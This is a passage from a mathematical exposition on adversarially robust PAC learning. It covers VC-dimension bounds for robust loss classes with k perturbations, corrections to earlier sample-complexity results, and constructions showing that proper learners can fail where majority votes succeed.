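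For a list of k numbers, the theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity of the combined class by the largest complexity at any single position, multiplied by √k and a power of a logarithm. Foster and Rakhlin prove this using covers. A cover at scale γ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within γ of one in the set on the whole sample. Choosing one function from each position's cover gives a combination, and these combinations cover the lists. By the Lipschitz condition, the maxima of the combinations cover the robust losses. The number of combinations is the product of the k cover sizes, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Rademacher complexity depends on the square root of this sum, which explains the factor √k.

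To return to Rademacher complexity at the end, the proof bounds the size of each cover using the fat-shattering dimension. This is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. It requires the functions to pass above or below a chosen level by a margin, instead of just switching labels. Converting between these measures adds the extra logarithms. The proof never compares a signed mixture with its signed members, so it avoids the mistake in Lemma 3.

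We can now apply the theorem to mixtures. At a single position the loss is an ordinary average, so the class has the same Rademacher complexity as F_j, which is at most of order √(d/m). Multiplying by √k and the logarithm gives

√(kd/m)·log^(3/2+α)(m/d)

up to a constant, where α can be any positive number. The constant depends on α, which is why α cannot simply be set to zero.

In the journal version of 2022, Attias and colleagues accordingly replaced k·log(k)·d with a slightly larger expression. The sample size is now of order

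(k·d·log^(3/2+α)(k·d) + log(1/δ))/ε².

A 2021 preprint had √(kd) in place of kd, which cannot be right. With k = 1, the adversary can only make a known change to each input, and the formula gives a sample size of about √d/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is smaller than the classical lower bound, which is of order d/ε². For d = 1,000,000, the preprint's expression is only about 51,000 before division by ε², even with the logarithm included and α close to zero.

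The square root probably remained from the bound on the Rademacher complexity. To make that bound at most ε, we have to square it when we solve for m:

m ≥ C·(kd/ε²)·log^(3+2α)(m/d).

Squaring removes the root over kd, as in the journal version, but it also doubles the exponent of the logarithm, which the journal's abstract still gives as 3/2 + α. Either that exponent should be 3 + 2α, or it needs a sharper proof than the contraction theorem alone provides. The linear dependence on k is correct either way. This inversion also leaves m/d inside the logarithm, so the logarithm depends on k and ε instead of k and d.

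The exponent affects any number calculated from the bounds. The following values are for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and α = 0, and they omit constants and the term for δ. Logarithms are natural, and kd stays inside the logarithm of both corrected bounds.

| Perturbations k | 2019 theorem | 2022 abstract | Same with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 99,000 | 980,000 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 1.8 million | 33 million |
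| 1,000 | 6.9 million | 28 million | 780 million |

### Whether the k-fold bound is tight

The 1989 bound was originally about unions of sets. If we represent a set by the function that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside, the union of k sets is represented by the maximum of their k functions. Geometers have studied how large the VC dimension of such unions can be, and their results show which parts of the factor k log k are necessary for the k-fold class.

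A simple example shows where the factor k comes from. Split dk points into k blocks of d points each, and consider the class of all sets that lie within a single block. This class has VC dimension d, because it shatters each block but no member contains points from two blocks. Every subset of the dk points is a union of k members, one from each block, so the class of k-fold unions has VC dimension at least dk.

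Whether the extra log k is necessary depends on the class. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii, 2018) reviews the earlier results. If the original class has VC dimension 1, the k-fold union has VC dimension at most k, and some classes reach k. In 2007, Eisenstat and Angluin used a random construction to show that, for every VC dimension of 5 or more, some classes match the 1989 bound up to a constant factor. Eisenstat closed most of the remaining gap in 2009 with a class of VC dimension at most 2 that also needs the logarithm. According to the summary in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025), such classes exist for VC dimensions 2, 3 and 4.

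These classes are abstract constructions, and more familiar classes can avoid the log k factor. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and unions of k intervals have VC dimension exactly 2k. They can pick out any subset of 2k points, because no subset has more than k separate runs. With 2k + 1 points, the alternating pattern that begins and ends with +1 requires k + 1 intervals. For k = 100, the VC dimension is 200, while the 1989 formula gives about 3,300.

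Half-spaces, the sets on one side of a linear boundary, behave differently as the dimension D of the input grows:

- In the plane, the VC dimension of a k-fold union is exactly 2k + 1.
- In three dimensions it is at most 4k, as Dobkin and Gunopulos proved.
- In four or more dimensions it grows like D·k·log(k), the same order as the upper bound.

Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii proved the lower bound in four dimensions and above, answering a question from the 1989 paper after some thirty years. Their proof draws on work about ε-nets. Given a family of sets, an ε-net is a small set of points that meets every member of the family containing at least a fraction ε of all the points. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) states the lower bound for three dimensions and above, but it should start at four. In three dimensions it would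 conflict with the upper bound of 4k, since k log k eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of k.

A lemma that covers every class of VC dimension 2 or more must therefore include the logarithm. But the logarithm disappears for some classes used in practice, including linear classifiers on inputs with two or three features.

### Why these lower bounds do not apply to robust learning

All these constructions choose the k sets independently. In robust classification, one classifier h determines the losses at every position, and H has VC dimension d. The condition on the VC dimension rules out most of the independent choices.

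Suppose that the perturbations at different positions lie in separate regions of the input space, and that H can shatter d points in each region. If H's behaviour in one region did not restrict its behaviour in another, H could label all dk points in every possible way. Its VC dimension would then be at least dk rather than d, and a proof that multiplied by k again would count that factor twice. The small case that contradicts Lemma 3 has this form. The errors at each position follow one of two patterns, which corresponds to a VC dimension of 1, but the class that combines these patterns freely has VC dimension 2.

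The class of all sets inside one block illustrates the same point. Each set defines a classifier that predicts +1 inside the set and −1 outside. Suppose that all training labels are −1 and no two inputs share a perturbation. A single classifier can err only inside its set, and so in only one block, while a union of k independently chosen sets can produce errors in k blocks. With blocks of one point each and k = 100, these unions shatter 100 examples, but the robust loss class shatters only one.

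So the lower bounds for unions prove that one cannot improve the k-fold lemma in general, but not that any robust learner needs k log k times as many examples. The same is true of the repaired bound for mixtures. A mixture uses the same weights at every position, but the contraction theorem measures each position separately and does not use this fact.

Other methods already avoided the factor. In the realizable setting, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a classifier that can be reconstructed from on the order of d·log(mk) training examples, and they noted the improvement over Attias and colleagues. In the agnostic setting, for d = 10, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, Ahmadi and colleagues' sample size for votes, which comes with a weaker guarantee, is about 4.8 million examples without constants or further logarithms,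 compared with 28 million under the 2022 bound.

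## Why log k suffices when one classifier faces every perturbation

The k-fold lemma allows a different classifier at each of the k positions in the list of perturbations, but robust classification uses a single classifier h at every position. Using this restriction shortens the proof and reduces the factor k log k to log k, at least for learners that output one member of H.

### Counting labellings of the enlarged sample

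Take m training examples and collect all their perturbations. This enlarged sample has at most mk points, or fewer if some inputs share perturbations. The labels that h assigns to these points determine its robust errors, because h errs on example i exactly when it gives some point in U(x_i) a label other than y_i. Two classifiers that agree on the whole enlarged sample therefore make the same robust errors. On m examples, the robust loss class cannot produce more error patterns than H produces labellings on mk points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this is at most

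(emk/d)^d.

We can check this on the thresholds with the shifts −2, 0 and 2, a negative example at 0 and a positive example at 1. The enlarged sample has the six points −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, on which thresholds produce seven labellings. Two are wrong only on the negative example, two only on the positive one, and three on both, which gives three error patterns. Three independently chosen thresholds would have 3·3·3 = 27 combinations of labellings, which yield all four error patterns.

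In the k-fold count, (em/d)^(dk), the number of perturbations multiplies the exponent. Here it multiplies only the base. To shatter m examples, the robust loss class needs 2^m error patterns, which requires

m ≤ d·log₂(emk/d).

The right-hand side still contains m, but only inside the logarithm. Since log₂(u) is at most u/2 + 0.09 for every positive u, we can put u = m/d and solve for m. The VC dimension v of the robust loss class is then at most

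2d·log₂(k) + 3.1d.

The next table compares this approach with the k-fold lemma for d = 10. The third column lists the values of m found by solving the inequality numerically, which are smaller than those from the closed formula. The last column gives the sample size at which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality guarantees uniform convergence of the robust error with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if we replace Π(2m) with (2emk/d)^d.

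| Perturbations k | k-fold bound on v | Enlarged-sample bound on v | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 981 | 77 | 111,000 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 116 | 131,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 430 million | 260 | 208,000 |
| 95 trillion | 92 quadrillion | 536 | 360,000 |

The last row is for the 20-word sentences with unrestricted synonym replacement. Protecting a single classifier against all 95 trillion versions takes about four times as many examples as the same inequality requires without an adversary. Each doubling of k raises the bound on v by only slightly more than d. Searching such a list is still a computational problem.

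### Sample bounds for RERM

By the uniform convergence bound in Montasser's 2023 thesis, a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for RERM in the agnostic setting. With the new bound on v, this becomes

(d·log(k) + log(1/δ))/ε²

for k of at least 2.

In the realizable setting, RERM returns a classifier with no robust training errors, so we only need to rule out classifiers that have none and still have a robust error above ε. The classical argument with a second sample bounds the probability that such a classifier exists by 2·(2emk/d)^d·2^(−εm/2), for m of at least 8/ε. Solving for m gives a sample size of order

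(d·log(k/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Here k and 1/ε appear inside the same logarithm. Inserting v into the general bound for ERM would instead have given the product log(k)·log(1/ε). For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the inequality requires about 2,200 examples for k = 1, about 3,700 for k = 100 and about 6,500 for k = 1,000,000.

These bounds are simple enough that one might expect them to have come first, but the earliest bounds with log k were for a more complicated learner. In 2019, *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* gave a realizable bound of order

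(d·log(k)/ε)·log(d·log(k)/ε) + (d/ε)·log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The learner in that paper outputs a majority vote and relies on boosting and sample compression, like the two-layer method of 2020. Boosting takes on the order of log(mk) rounds before the majority is right at every perturbed point, and each round uses on the order of d training examples. The number of examples needed to rebuild the vote therefore grows with log k, and so does the sample size.

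For the agnostic setting, the paper reduces the problem to the realizable one. The sample size is of order d·log(k)/ε², multiplied by a power of log(d·log(k)/ε), plus log(1/δ)/ε². It grows with k as log(k)·(log log k)³. The (log log k)³ factor is not always negligible. With natural logarithms and k = 95 trillion, it is about 42, while log k is about 32.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro wrote that their argument did not apply to RERM, and left open whether it or any other proper learner could achieve a polylogarithmic dependence on k (growth no faster than a power of log k). The enlarged-sample count shows that RERM can, and without the extra factor. Montasser proves the bound on v in a few lines in his thesis and credits it to the 2022 article by Attias and colleagues, although its abstract gives only the bound for mixtures. In his 2026 paper, Montasser also credits Attias and colleagues with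 the realizable bound, in the form d·log(k)/ε up to further logarithms, and notes that a single call to RERM attains it.

### A class that needs log k

For uniform convergence, a more careful count can't also remove log k. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* contains a construction in which H has VC dimension 1 but the robust loss class shatters as many examples as we like, if the inputs have enough perturbations.

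The construction uses s inputs x_1, ..., x_s, all labeled +1, no two of which share a perturbation. H contains one classifier h_b for every string b of s bits. If b has a 1 in position i, h_b errs on exactly one perturbation of x_i, and no other classifier errs on that perturbation. If b has a 0 in position i, h_b is right on all perturbations of x_i. Half of the 2^s strings have a 1 in any given position, so each input needs 2^(s−1) perturbations, which can include the unaltered input.

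For s = 4 there are 16 classifiers and k = 8 perturbations per input. Each perturbation in the table has the same label as the only classifier that misclassifies it. The same string in different rows refers to different points, so there are 32 points in total.

| Input | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| x_1 | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |
| x_2 | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111, 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |
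| x_3 | 0010, 0011, 0110, 0111, 1010, 1011, 1110, 1111 |
| x_4 | 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111, 1001, 1011, 1101, 1111 |

For example, the classifier h_1010 predicts −1 at the two points labeled 1010, in the first and third rows, and +1 at the other 30 points. Its robust loss is therefore 1 on x_1 and x_3 and 0 on x_2 and x_4. The classifier h_0000 predicts +1 everywhere and has no robust errors, while h_1111 has a robust error on every input.

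The VC dimension of H is 1. H shatters any single point in the table, since one classifier predicts −1 there and the other 15 predict +1. To shatter two points, H would have to produce all four labellings. If the two points have the same name, every classifier gives them the same label, so H cannot produce (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). If they have different names, no classifier predicts −1 at both.

The robust loss class, however, shatters all four examples. Whatever error pattern we ask for, we can write it as a string b with a 1 for each error, and h_b has exactly this pattern. For general s, we have k = 2^(s−1), so the number of shattered examples is

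s = 1 + log₂(k).

The construction shatters close to the largest possible number of examples. A class of VC dimension 1 produces at most n + 1 labellings on n points. Five examples with eight perturbations each give 40 points and so at most 41 labellings, which could include all 32 error patterns. Six examples give 48 points and at most 49 labellings, too few for 64 patterns. For k = 8, the robust loss class of any H with d = 1 can therefore shatter at most five examples, and the construction shatters four. For k = 2^20 (about a million), the construction shatters 21 and the upper limit is 24.

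We can extend the example to any d by placing d copies in separate regions of the input space. Let H contain every combination of one classifier from each region. The VC dimensions of the copies add up, so H has VC dimension d, and the robust loss class shatters d·(1 + log₂(k)) examples. Uniform convergence over a class of VC dimension v requires on the order of v/ε² examples in the worst case, so the d·log(k)/ε² bound is the best possible for uniform convergence, apart from constants.

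Suppose the four inputs in the table are equally likely and the training sample contains only x_1 and x_2. The classifier h_0011 has no robust training errors, but its robust error is 50%. RERM may return either h_0011 or h_0000, which is right everywhere. With k = 2^20 and 21 equally likely inputs, a sample of ten examples misses at least 11 inputs, so some classifier has a robust training error of zero and a robust error of at least 52%. Yet thresholds on a line, which also have VC dimension 1, were no harder to learn with three shifts than without an adversary.

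In a variation of the construction, every proper learner needs a sample that grows with log k, so this growth does not depend on RERM breaking ties against h_0000.

### Lists that are easier than their length suggests

The bound depends only on d and k, so it has to allow for the worst arrangement of perturbations, such as the private points in the construction. For a particular H and U, v can be much lower than the bound.

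For thresholds, only the two extreme shifts matter. If a threshold labels a negative input correctly after the largest shift to the right, it also does so after every smaller one, and the same is true of positive inputs and shifts to the left. Adding a million shifts between −2 and 2 would therefore leave v at 1.

Linear classifiers behave similarly when perturbations lie on a line. Suppose the adversary can multiply the brightness of an image by any of 1,000 factors between 0.5 and 1.5, without clipping the pixel values. The altered images lie on a straight segment, and a linear classifier that labels both ends correctly also labels every image between them correctly. We can therefore use k = 2 instead of k = 1,000, which lowers the enlarged-sample bound on v from 153 to 46 when d = 10. In more general lists, we need to count only the perturbations that are not weighted averages of others.

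A powerful adversary can even make v smaller than d. Suppose there are only k possible inputs, the adversary can turn each into any other, and H contains all 2^k classifiers. H then has VC dimension k. But a classifier that uses both labels errs somewhere in every perturbation set, so only the two constant classifiers can be robustly right, and the robust loss class has VC dimension 1. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* uses an infinite version of this example to show that a class can be robustly learnable even if its VC dimension is infinite, because the adversary leaves so few useful classifiers to choose from.

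### Majority votes

The enlarged-sample count also works for a majority vote of T classifiers from H, where T is odd so that there are no ties. The labellings of the T members determine the labelling of the vote, so votes produce at most

(emk/d)^(dT)

labellings of the enlarged sample. Their robust loss class can shatter m examples only if m ≤ dT·log₂(emk/d), which makes its VC dimension at most of order dT·log(kT). For d = 10, k = 100 and T = 3, the numerical limit is 402, compared with 116 for a single classifier. The dependence on k remains logarithmic as long as T does not depend on k.

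In the game algorithm, the number of rounds T does depend on k, since it has to grow like log(k)/ε² to keep the training error within ε of optimal. With this T, the VC dimension of the vote's loss class is of order d·log²(k)/ε², up to another logarithm, and the agnostic sample size is of order d·log²(k)/ε⁴. This matches the sample size Ahmadi and colleagues gave for votes. One factor of log k comes from the number of members in the vote, and the other from the number of points they have to label.

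Even with log k in the uniform convergence bound, a vote can be much more robust than its members. In the example with 16 classifiers, at most one is wrong at any perturbed point. Any three different members of H therefore form a majority vote that is right everywhere, even if two of them are h_0111 and h_1111. The uniform convergence bound doesn't reflect this, because it must also hold for a vote in which all T members are the same bad classifier.

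### Mixtures

Exactly one of the 16 classifiers errs at each perturbed point, so an equal-weight mixture of all 16 has robust loss 1/16 on each input, even though the robust losses of its members average 1/2. A bound for mixtures must therefore account for how the members' errors overlap within U(x).

For equal-weight mixtures of a fixed number of classifiers, the count from the previous section still limits the number of possible loss patterns. With arbitrary weights there may be infinitely many patterns, but we can approximate them with finitely many. The following bound is a derivation from standard steps and not a published theorem, so it deserves more caution than the results above. The idea is to thin the mixture, as Feige and colleagues did, but to control all mk points at once:

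1. Fix the m examples and draw N classifiers independently from the mixture Q. At any one perturbed point, Hoeffding's inequality bounds by 2·exp(−2Nγ²) the probability that the share of classifiers in error differs from Q's error probability by more than γ.
2. Add up these probabilities over the mk points. If N is slightly larger than ln(2mk)/(2γ²), the total is below 1, so at least one draw must be within γ of Q at every perturbed point.
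3. The largest error probability in U(x) then also changes by at most γ, so the thinned mixture has a robust loss within γ of Q's on every example.
4. The N classifiers have at most (emk/d)^(dN) combinations of labellings on the enlarged sample. This many thinned mixtures are enough to approximate all mixtures on the sample.

The second step is the union bound that was missing from the proof by Feige and colleagues. Together the four steps produce a cover of the robust losses at scale γ. If C(γ) is its size, then, ignoring the rounding of N,

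ln C(γ) ≤ d·ln(2mk)·ln(emk/d)/(2γ²).

The number k appears only inside logarithms because the same N classifiers work for every position in the list. By contrast, the contraction argument behind the 2022 bound requires a separate cover for each position.

To turn covers into a bound on the robust error, we use a version of chaining, a method that combines approximations at many scales. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) states it for a related training problem, and also controls the adversarial losses through covers in the maximum norm over perturbations. The inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error exceeds the robust training error by at most

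inf over α > 0 of (8α + (24/√m)·∫ from α to 1 of √(ln C(γ)) dγ) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/m).

Since √(ln C(γ)) is proportional to 1/γ, the integral contributes only a factor ln(1/α). Choosing α = 1/√m, we get a bound of

8/√m + (12·ln(m)/√m)·√(d·ln(2mk)·ln(emk/d)/2) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/m).

To make this at most ε, it is enough to have m of order

(d·log²(mk)·log²(m) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Apart from logarithms of m, the dependence is therefore log²(k) in k and the usual 1/ε² in ε. Approximating at a single scale would have given a factor of 1/ε⁴, as in the theorem of Feige and colleagues. The argument here also avoids the step that invalidated Lemma 3 of the 2019 paper.

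The extra logarithms make the bound worse for short lists. The values below compare it with the bound in the 2022 abstract of Attias and colleagues, with α again set to zero. They use d = 10 and ε = 0.1 and omit constants and the δ term.

| Perturbations k | 2022 abstract | Thinning on all mk points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 million | 260 million |
| 10,000 | 390 million | 320 million |
| 1,000,000 | 65 billion | 450 million |

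Including the constants 12 and 24 would raise the values in the last column considerably, so the bound is useful for understanding how the sample size depends on k, but not for deciding how large a training set should be.

The exponent 2 on log k may be an artefact of the method. One of the two logarithms comes from the number N of classifiers in the thinned mixture. By the lemma from Moran and Yehudayoff, an N of order d*/γ² is enough, where d* is the dual VC dimension. This replaces one factor of log(mk) with d*, so the sample size is of order d·d*·log(k)/ε², up to logarithms of m. For linear classifiers, d* is close to d, so the bound improves only if log k is larger than d. Applying a covering theorem by Rudelson and Vershynin to the whole enlarged sample should reduce the exponent on log k to just above 1 without introducing d*.

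Uniform convergence cannot bring the exponent below 1. Each classifier in H is also a mixture that puts all its weight on that classifier, so the construction with private perturbations applies to mixtures too.

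## What fails when the perturbation set is infinite

If pixel values are real numbers, there are infinitely many pictures within a small distance of the original, so k is infinite. The sample sizes in the k log k and log k bounds are then infinite too, but robust learning may still be possible, and RERM may still work. For some classes an infinite k makes no difference. For others the robust training error no longer reliably estimates the robust error, but a learner can still find the best member of H. There are also classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it gets.

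### When only the bound fails

An infinite upper bound on the number of examples needed guarantees nothing, but a small sample may still be enough. If the adversary can shift a point on a line by any real number between −2 and 2, only the two extreme shifts matter for thresholds, as before, and RERM needs no more examples than it did with three shifts. Linear classifiers don't need a finite perturbation set either. For inputs with D features, *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019) gives their VC dimension as D + 1, both without an adversary and with one that can move each point anywhere in a ball around it.

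Digital images are also discrete. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If the adversary may change every number by up to 8 levels, k is at most 17^3072 and log₂(k) is about 12,600. The enlarged-sample count then gives a finite bound of about 25,000·d on the VC dimension of the robust loss class, though this is too large to be of much practical use.

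### When uniform convergence fails

In the shattering example with private perturbations, a list of length k limited the number s of shattered inputs to 1 + log₂(k). A ball contains infinitely many points, so s can be as large as we like.

To get a single class that works for every s, we can place the example for each s in its own region of the input space and let every classifier predict +1 outside its region. At most one classifier labels any given point −1, so H still has VC dimension 1, but the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension because it shatters sets of every size.

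For this class, no sample size gives uniform convergence. Suppose the learner has 1,000 examples and the distribution is uniform on the copy with a million inputs. Some classifier is right on every perturbation of the sampled inputs but errs somewhere in the perturbation set of every other input. Its robust training error is zero, but its robust error is at least 99.9%. RERM may return this classifier. The same failure can occur with a larger sample if the distribution is uniform on a copy with more inputs.

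Even so, a proper learner for this class needs no data. Every copy includes the classifier for the all-zero string, which predicts +1 everywhere and so is right on every positive example. No member of H is robustly right on a negative example, because each predicts −1 at only finitely many points and a ball has infinitely many. A learner that always returns this constant classifier is therefore optimal for every distribution.

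In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable only if its loss class has finite VC dimension. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* treats robust learning as a case of what Vapnik called general learning, where this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

To defeat every proper learner, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro removed the constant classifier and made every member of H err on a third of the inputs. Their theorem is about the realizable setting, with balls of a fixed radius as perturbation sets. For a given sample size m, the construction is as follows:

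1. Take 3m inputs with label +1 whose perturbation sets do not overlap. As before, build one classifier for each string of 3m bits, with an error at a private perturbation of each input whose bit is 1.
2. Keep only the strings with exactly m ones. Every remaining classifier has a robust error on exactly m inputs and is right on all perturbations of the other 2m. Removing classifiers cannot raise the VC dimension, so it is still 1.
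3. Choose 2m of the inputs at random without telling the learner which ones, and let the data distribution be uniform on them. The classifier whose ones are at the m omitted inputs has robust error zero.
4. Draw m examples from this distribution and give them to the learner.

The sample contains at most m different inputs, and a proper learner has to output a classifier that errs on m of the 3m inputs. If the classifier makes no errors on the sample, all m errors fall on unsampled inputs. They are harmless only if those are the m inputs that the distribution omits. The sample gives no information about which unsampled inputs are omitted, because every set of 2m inputs that includes the sampled ones would have produced this sample with the same probability.

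If the sample contains r different inputs, each of the other 3m − r has positive probability under the data distribution with chance

(2m − r)/(3m − r) ≥ 1/2,

where the inequality holds because r is at most m. An error on a sampled input is certain to count. So of the classifier's m errors, at least m/2 are expected to fall on the 2m inputs that can occur. Each of these inputs has probability 1/(2m), which makes the expected robust error at least 1/4. This is an average over the random choice in step 3, so for at least one choice the learner's expected robust error is 1/4 or more.

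The published proof counts only errors on unseen inputs, so it covers only learners that make no robust errors on the sample. A learner could also make some of its m errors on the sample. Counting those errors too, as above, extends the proof to every proper learner.

It remains to bound how often the learner fails. Let q be the probability that its robust error exceeds 1/8. Since the robust error is never above 1,

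1/4 ≤ q·1 + (1 − q)·1/8,

so q is at least 1/7, which is the constant in the paper. We can do slightly better, because a classifier with m errors has a robust error of at most 1/2 on 2m equally likely inputs. Replacing the 1 with 1/2 gives q ≥ 1/3.

For m = 2 there are six inputs and 15 classifiers, and the distribution is uniform on four of the inputs. Suppose the learner sees x_1 and x_2. The distribution also includes two of the other four inputs, and the six possible pairs are equally likely. If the learner returns the classifier with errors on x_5 and x_6, its robust error is 0 for one of these pairs, 25% for four of them and 50% for one. The average is 25%, and by symmetry it is the same for the other five classifiers without robust training errors.

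The class so far depends on the sample size m. To obtain one class for all sample sizes, the proof gives every m its own block of 3m inputs, far from the others. It also makes every classifier predict −1 at the unaltered inputs of all other blocks, so its robust error there is 100%. Otherwise, a classifier from one block would predict +1 throughout the others and have zero robust error on them.

The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For each private perturbation, only one classifier predicts −1 there, so no shattered pair can include it. No two unaltered inputs can be shattered either, because two from the same block always get the same label and two from different blocks never both get +1. Every classifier predicts +1 at all other points, so they can't belong to a shattered pair.

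Therefore, for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1, no proper learner has a sample size that is enough for every distribution. The hard distribution depends on m, and once RERM has seen all 2m of its inputs, it makes no robust errors on them. But the learner cannot know in advance which block its data will come from, so it cannot know how many examples to collect.

### Finite lists and the factor log k

The same construction gives a lower bound for finite lists. Each input needs a private perturbation for every string that has m ones and includes a 1 at that input's position. There are C(3m − 1, m − 1) such strings, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This number is less than 6.75^m/3, so the construction fits into lists of length k for every m up to

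log₂(3k)/2.76.

With a million perturbations per input, an exact count allows m = 8, so there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails when given eight examples. With the 95 trillion versions of a 20-word sentence, m rises only to 18. These samples are small, but the argument works for every k, so no sample bound for proper learners can be independent of k.

Two standard steps extend the argument to other values of d and ε. Placing d copies of the construction in separate regions and allowing every combination of their classifiers raises the requirement to order d·log(k). Putting most of the probability on one additional input that every classifier labels correctly makes the hard inputs rare, which multiplies the requirement by 1/ε. When k is at least 1/ε, the result has the same order as RERM's bound of d·log(k/ε)/ε, so no proper learner can improve on RERM's worst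 case in the realizable setting by more than a constant factor.

### Do the errors have to be isolated points?

The classifiers in this proof err at single points, which have no volume, so an adversary would have to find those exact points. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) examines a milder criterion that counts an example as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fixed share ρ of the perturbation ball. Proper learning still fails for a class of VC dimension at most 1, with the same constants 1/8 and 1/7.

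Raman and colleagues replace each private point with a small private region. All classifiers also err on a common region that fills exactly the allowed share ρ of each ball, so even a tiny private region exceeds the limit. With ρ = 10% and m = 10, a private region fills less than a billionth of the ball. The result shows that the failure does not require errors at single points, but it depends on classifiers that are exactly at the limit. They also prove that if the loss instead rises gradually with the share of misclassified perturbations, ERM for that loss learns every class of finite VC dimension.

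Another way to weaken the requirement is tolerance, where the learner is tested on one perturbation set but compared with the best classifier under a slightly larger one. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, show that proper learning can fail here too, for Euclidean balls in any dimension and a class of VC dimension 1. In the construction above, if the private points all lie inside the smaller balls and the larger balls don't overlap, each classifier errs on the same inputs under both perturbation sets, so the same proof applies.

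Tolerance does make a simple repair possible. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM with the larger perturbation set and then replace the label at each point with the majority label in a small ball around it. This removes an error at a single point, because a point has no volume. The resulting classifier is usually not in H, but it stays close to a member of H.

The proof also assumes that infinitely many disjoint balls fit into the input space, which is impossible if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Proper learners still fail under this restriction, because the perturbation sets may overlap as long as each contains points that no other set does. With two pixels and a limit on the change in each, the perturbation sets are squares. If their centres lie on a line that slopes down to the right, the upper right corner of each square lies outside all the others. Each square then has points near that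 corner that no other square contains, however many squares there are.

The absence of a constant classifier matters more. No proper learner can learn the combined class, but if we add the classifier that predicts +1 everywhere, a proper learner needs no data, even though the VC dimension rises from 1 to 2. It can always return the added classifier, which is optimal for every distribution by the same argument as before.

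### How far this resembles a neural network

Networks can make errors that resemble these isolated points. A network with one input and three hidden ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, can predict −1 in a narrow interval and +1 everywhere else. The interval always has some width because the network's output is continuous, and narrowing the interval requires larger weights.

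However, the theorem requires a class in which one string fixes the positions of all m errors. An architecture that can place m narrow intervals anywhere can give any m points any labels, so its VC dimension is at least m. Ordinary learning then needs on the order of m examples in the worst case, and the construction no longer shows that robust learning needs more. Such an architecture can also represent the constant classifier. This doesn't rule out a gap between robust and ordinary learning for networks, but proving one would require a different construction.

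Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro only advised researchers who study a particular class, such as neural networks, to consider that proper learning might not be enough. They left open whether there is a gap between proper and improper learning for any specific architecture of interest, possibly with a limit on the size of the weights.

Experiments are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention robust overfitting, where continued adversarial training lowers the robust training loss but worsens robust performance on new data. Montasser sees the theorem as a counterpart to earlier experiments in which adversarially trained models had low robust error on training data and high robust error on new data. A class with a large but finite VC dimension would overfit in the same way if the sample were too small, so we can't tell from these experiments whether RERM would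 fail at every sample size.

A 2018 theoretical result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues is compatible with learning robustly at the classical rates, though it too is easy to misread as evidence for this kind of failure. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* recounts that they studied data from two spherical Gaussian distributions in D dimensions. A constant number of examples was enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy required at least on the order of √D/log(D) examples, even with improper learning. The two requirements differ because ordinary learning is unusually easy on this distribution. Linear classifiers have VC dimension D + 1, so the classical bound allows on the order of D examples, which is more than the robust requirement.

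### Why a vote still works

For every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map, some improper learner achieves robust PAC learning. The first proof, from 2019, gave a sample size that could be exponential in d, and proofs from 2026 reduced it to the classical rates.

In the example with six inputs, an improper learner can do better than a proper one. After the learner has seen x_1 and x_2, six classifiers have no robust training errors. Three of them err somewhere in the perturbation set of x_3, so a randomly chosen one fails on x_3 with probability 1/2. But at most one of the six errs on any given perturbation, so their majority vote is right everywhere, as in the example with 16 classifiers. Montasser's 2026 proof generalises this by showing that, although many classifiers may each err on some perturbation of an input, on most inputs few of them err on the same one.

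The vote predicts +1 everywhere in this example, so it lies outside H. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner succeeds if H always contains a good enough substitute for a vote. The condition uses the projection number p, the smallest whole number of at least 2 with the following property: for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a share 1/p of them disagree with it. If p is finite, a proper robust learner needs at most on the order of

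(p·d·log(p) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for any perturbation map.

For the 15 classifiers on six inputs, p is 15. If all 15 vote, only one disagrees with the majority at each private perturbation, a share of 1/15. With p = 14, the substitute would have to predict +1 at all of these points, but no classifier in the class does. As the blocks get larger, more classifiers can vote in this way, and p is infinite for the combined class.

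## Conditions under which continuous perturbation sets can be handled

The failures with infinite perturbation sets depend on classifiers that err at isolated points or in tiny regions. A learner that uses a single member of H can still succeed if we rule out such classifiers or ask for slightly less than full robustness, though both options have drawbacks.

### Half-spaces and norm balls

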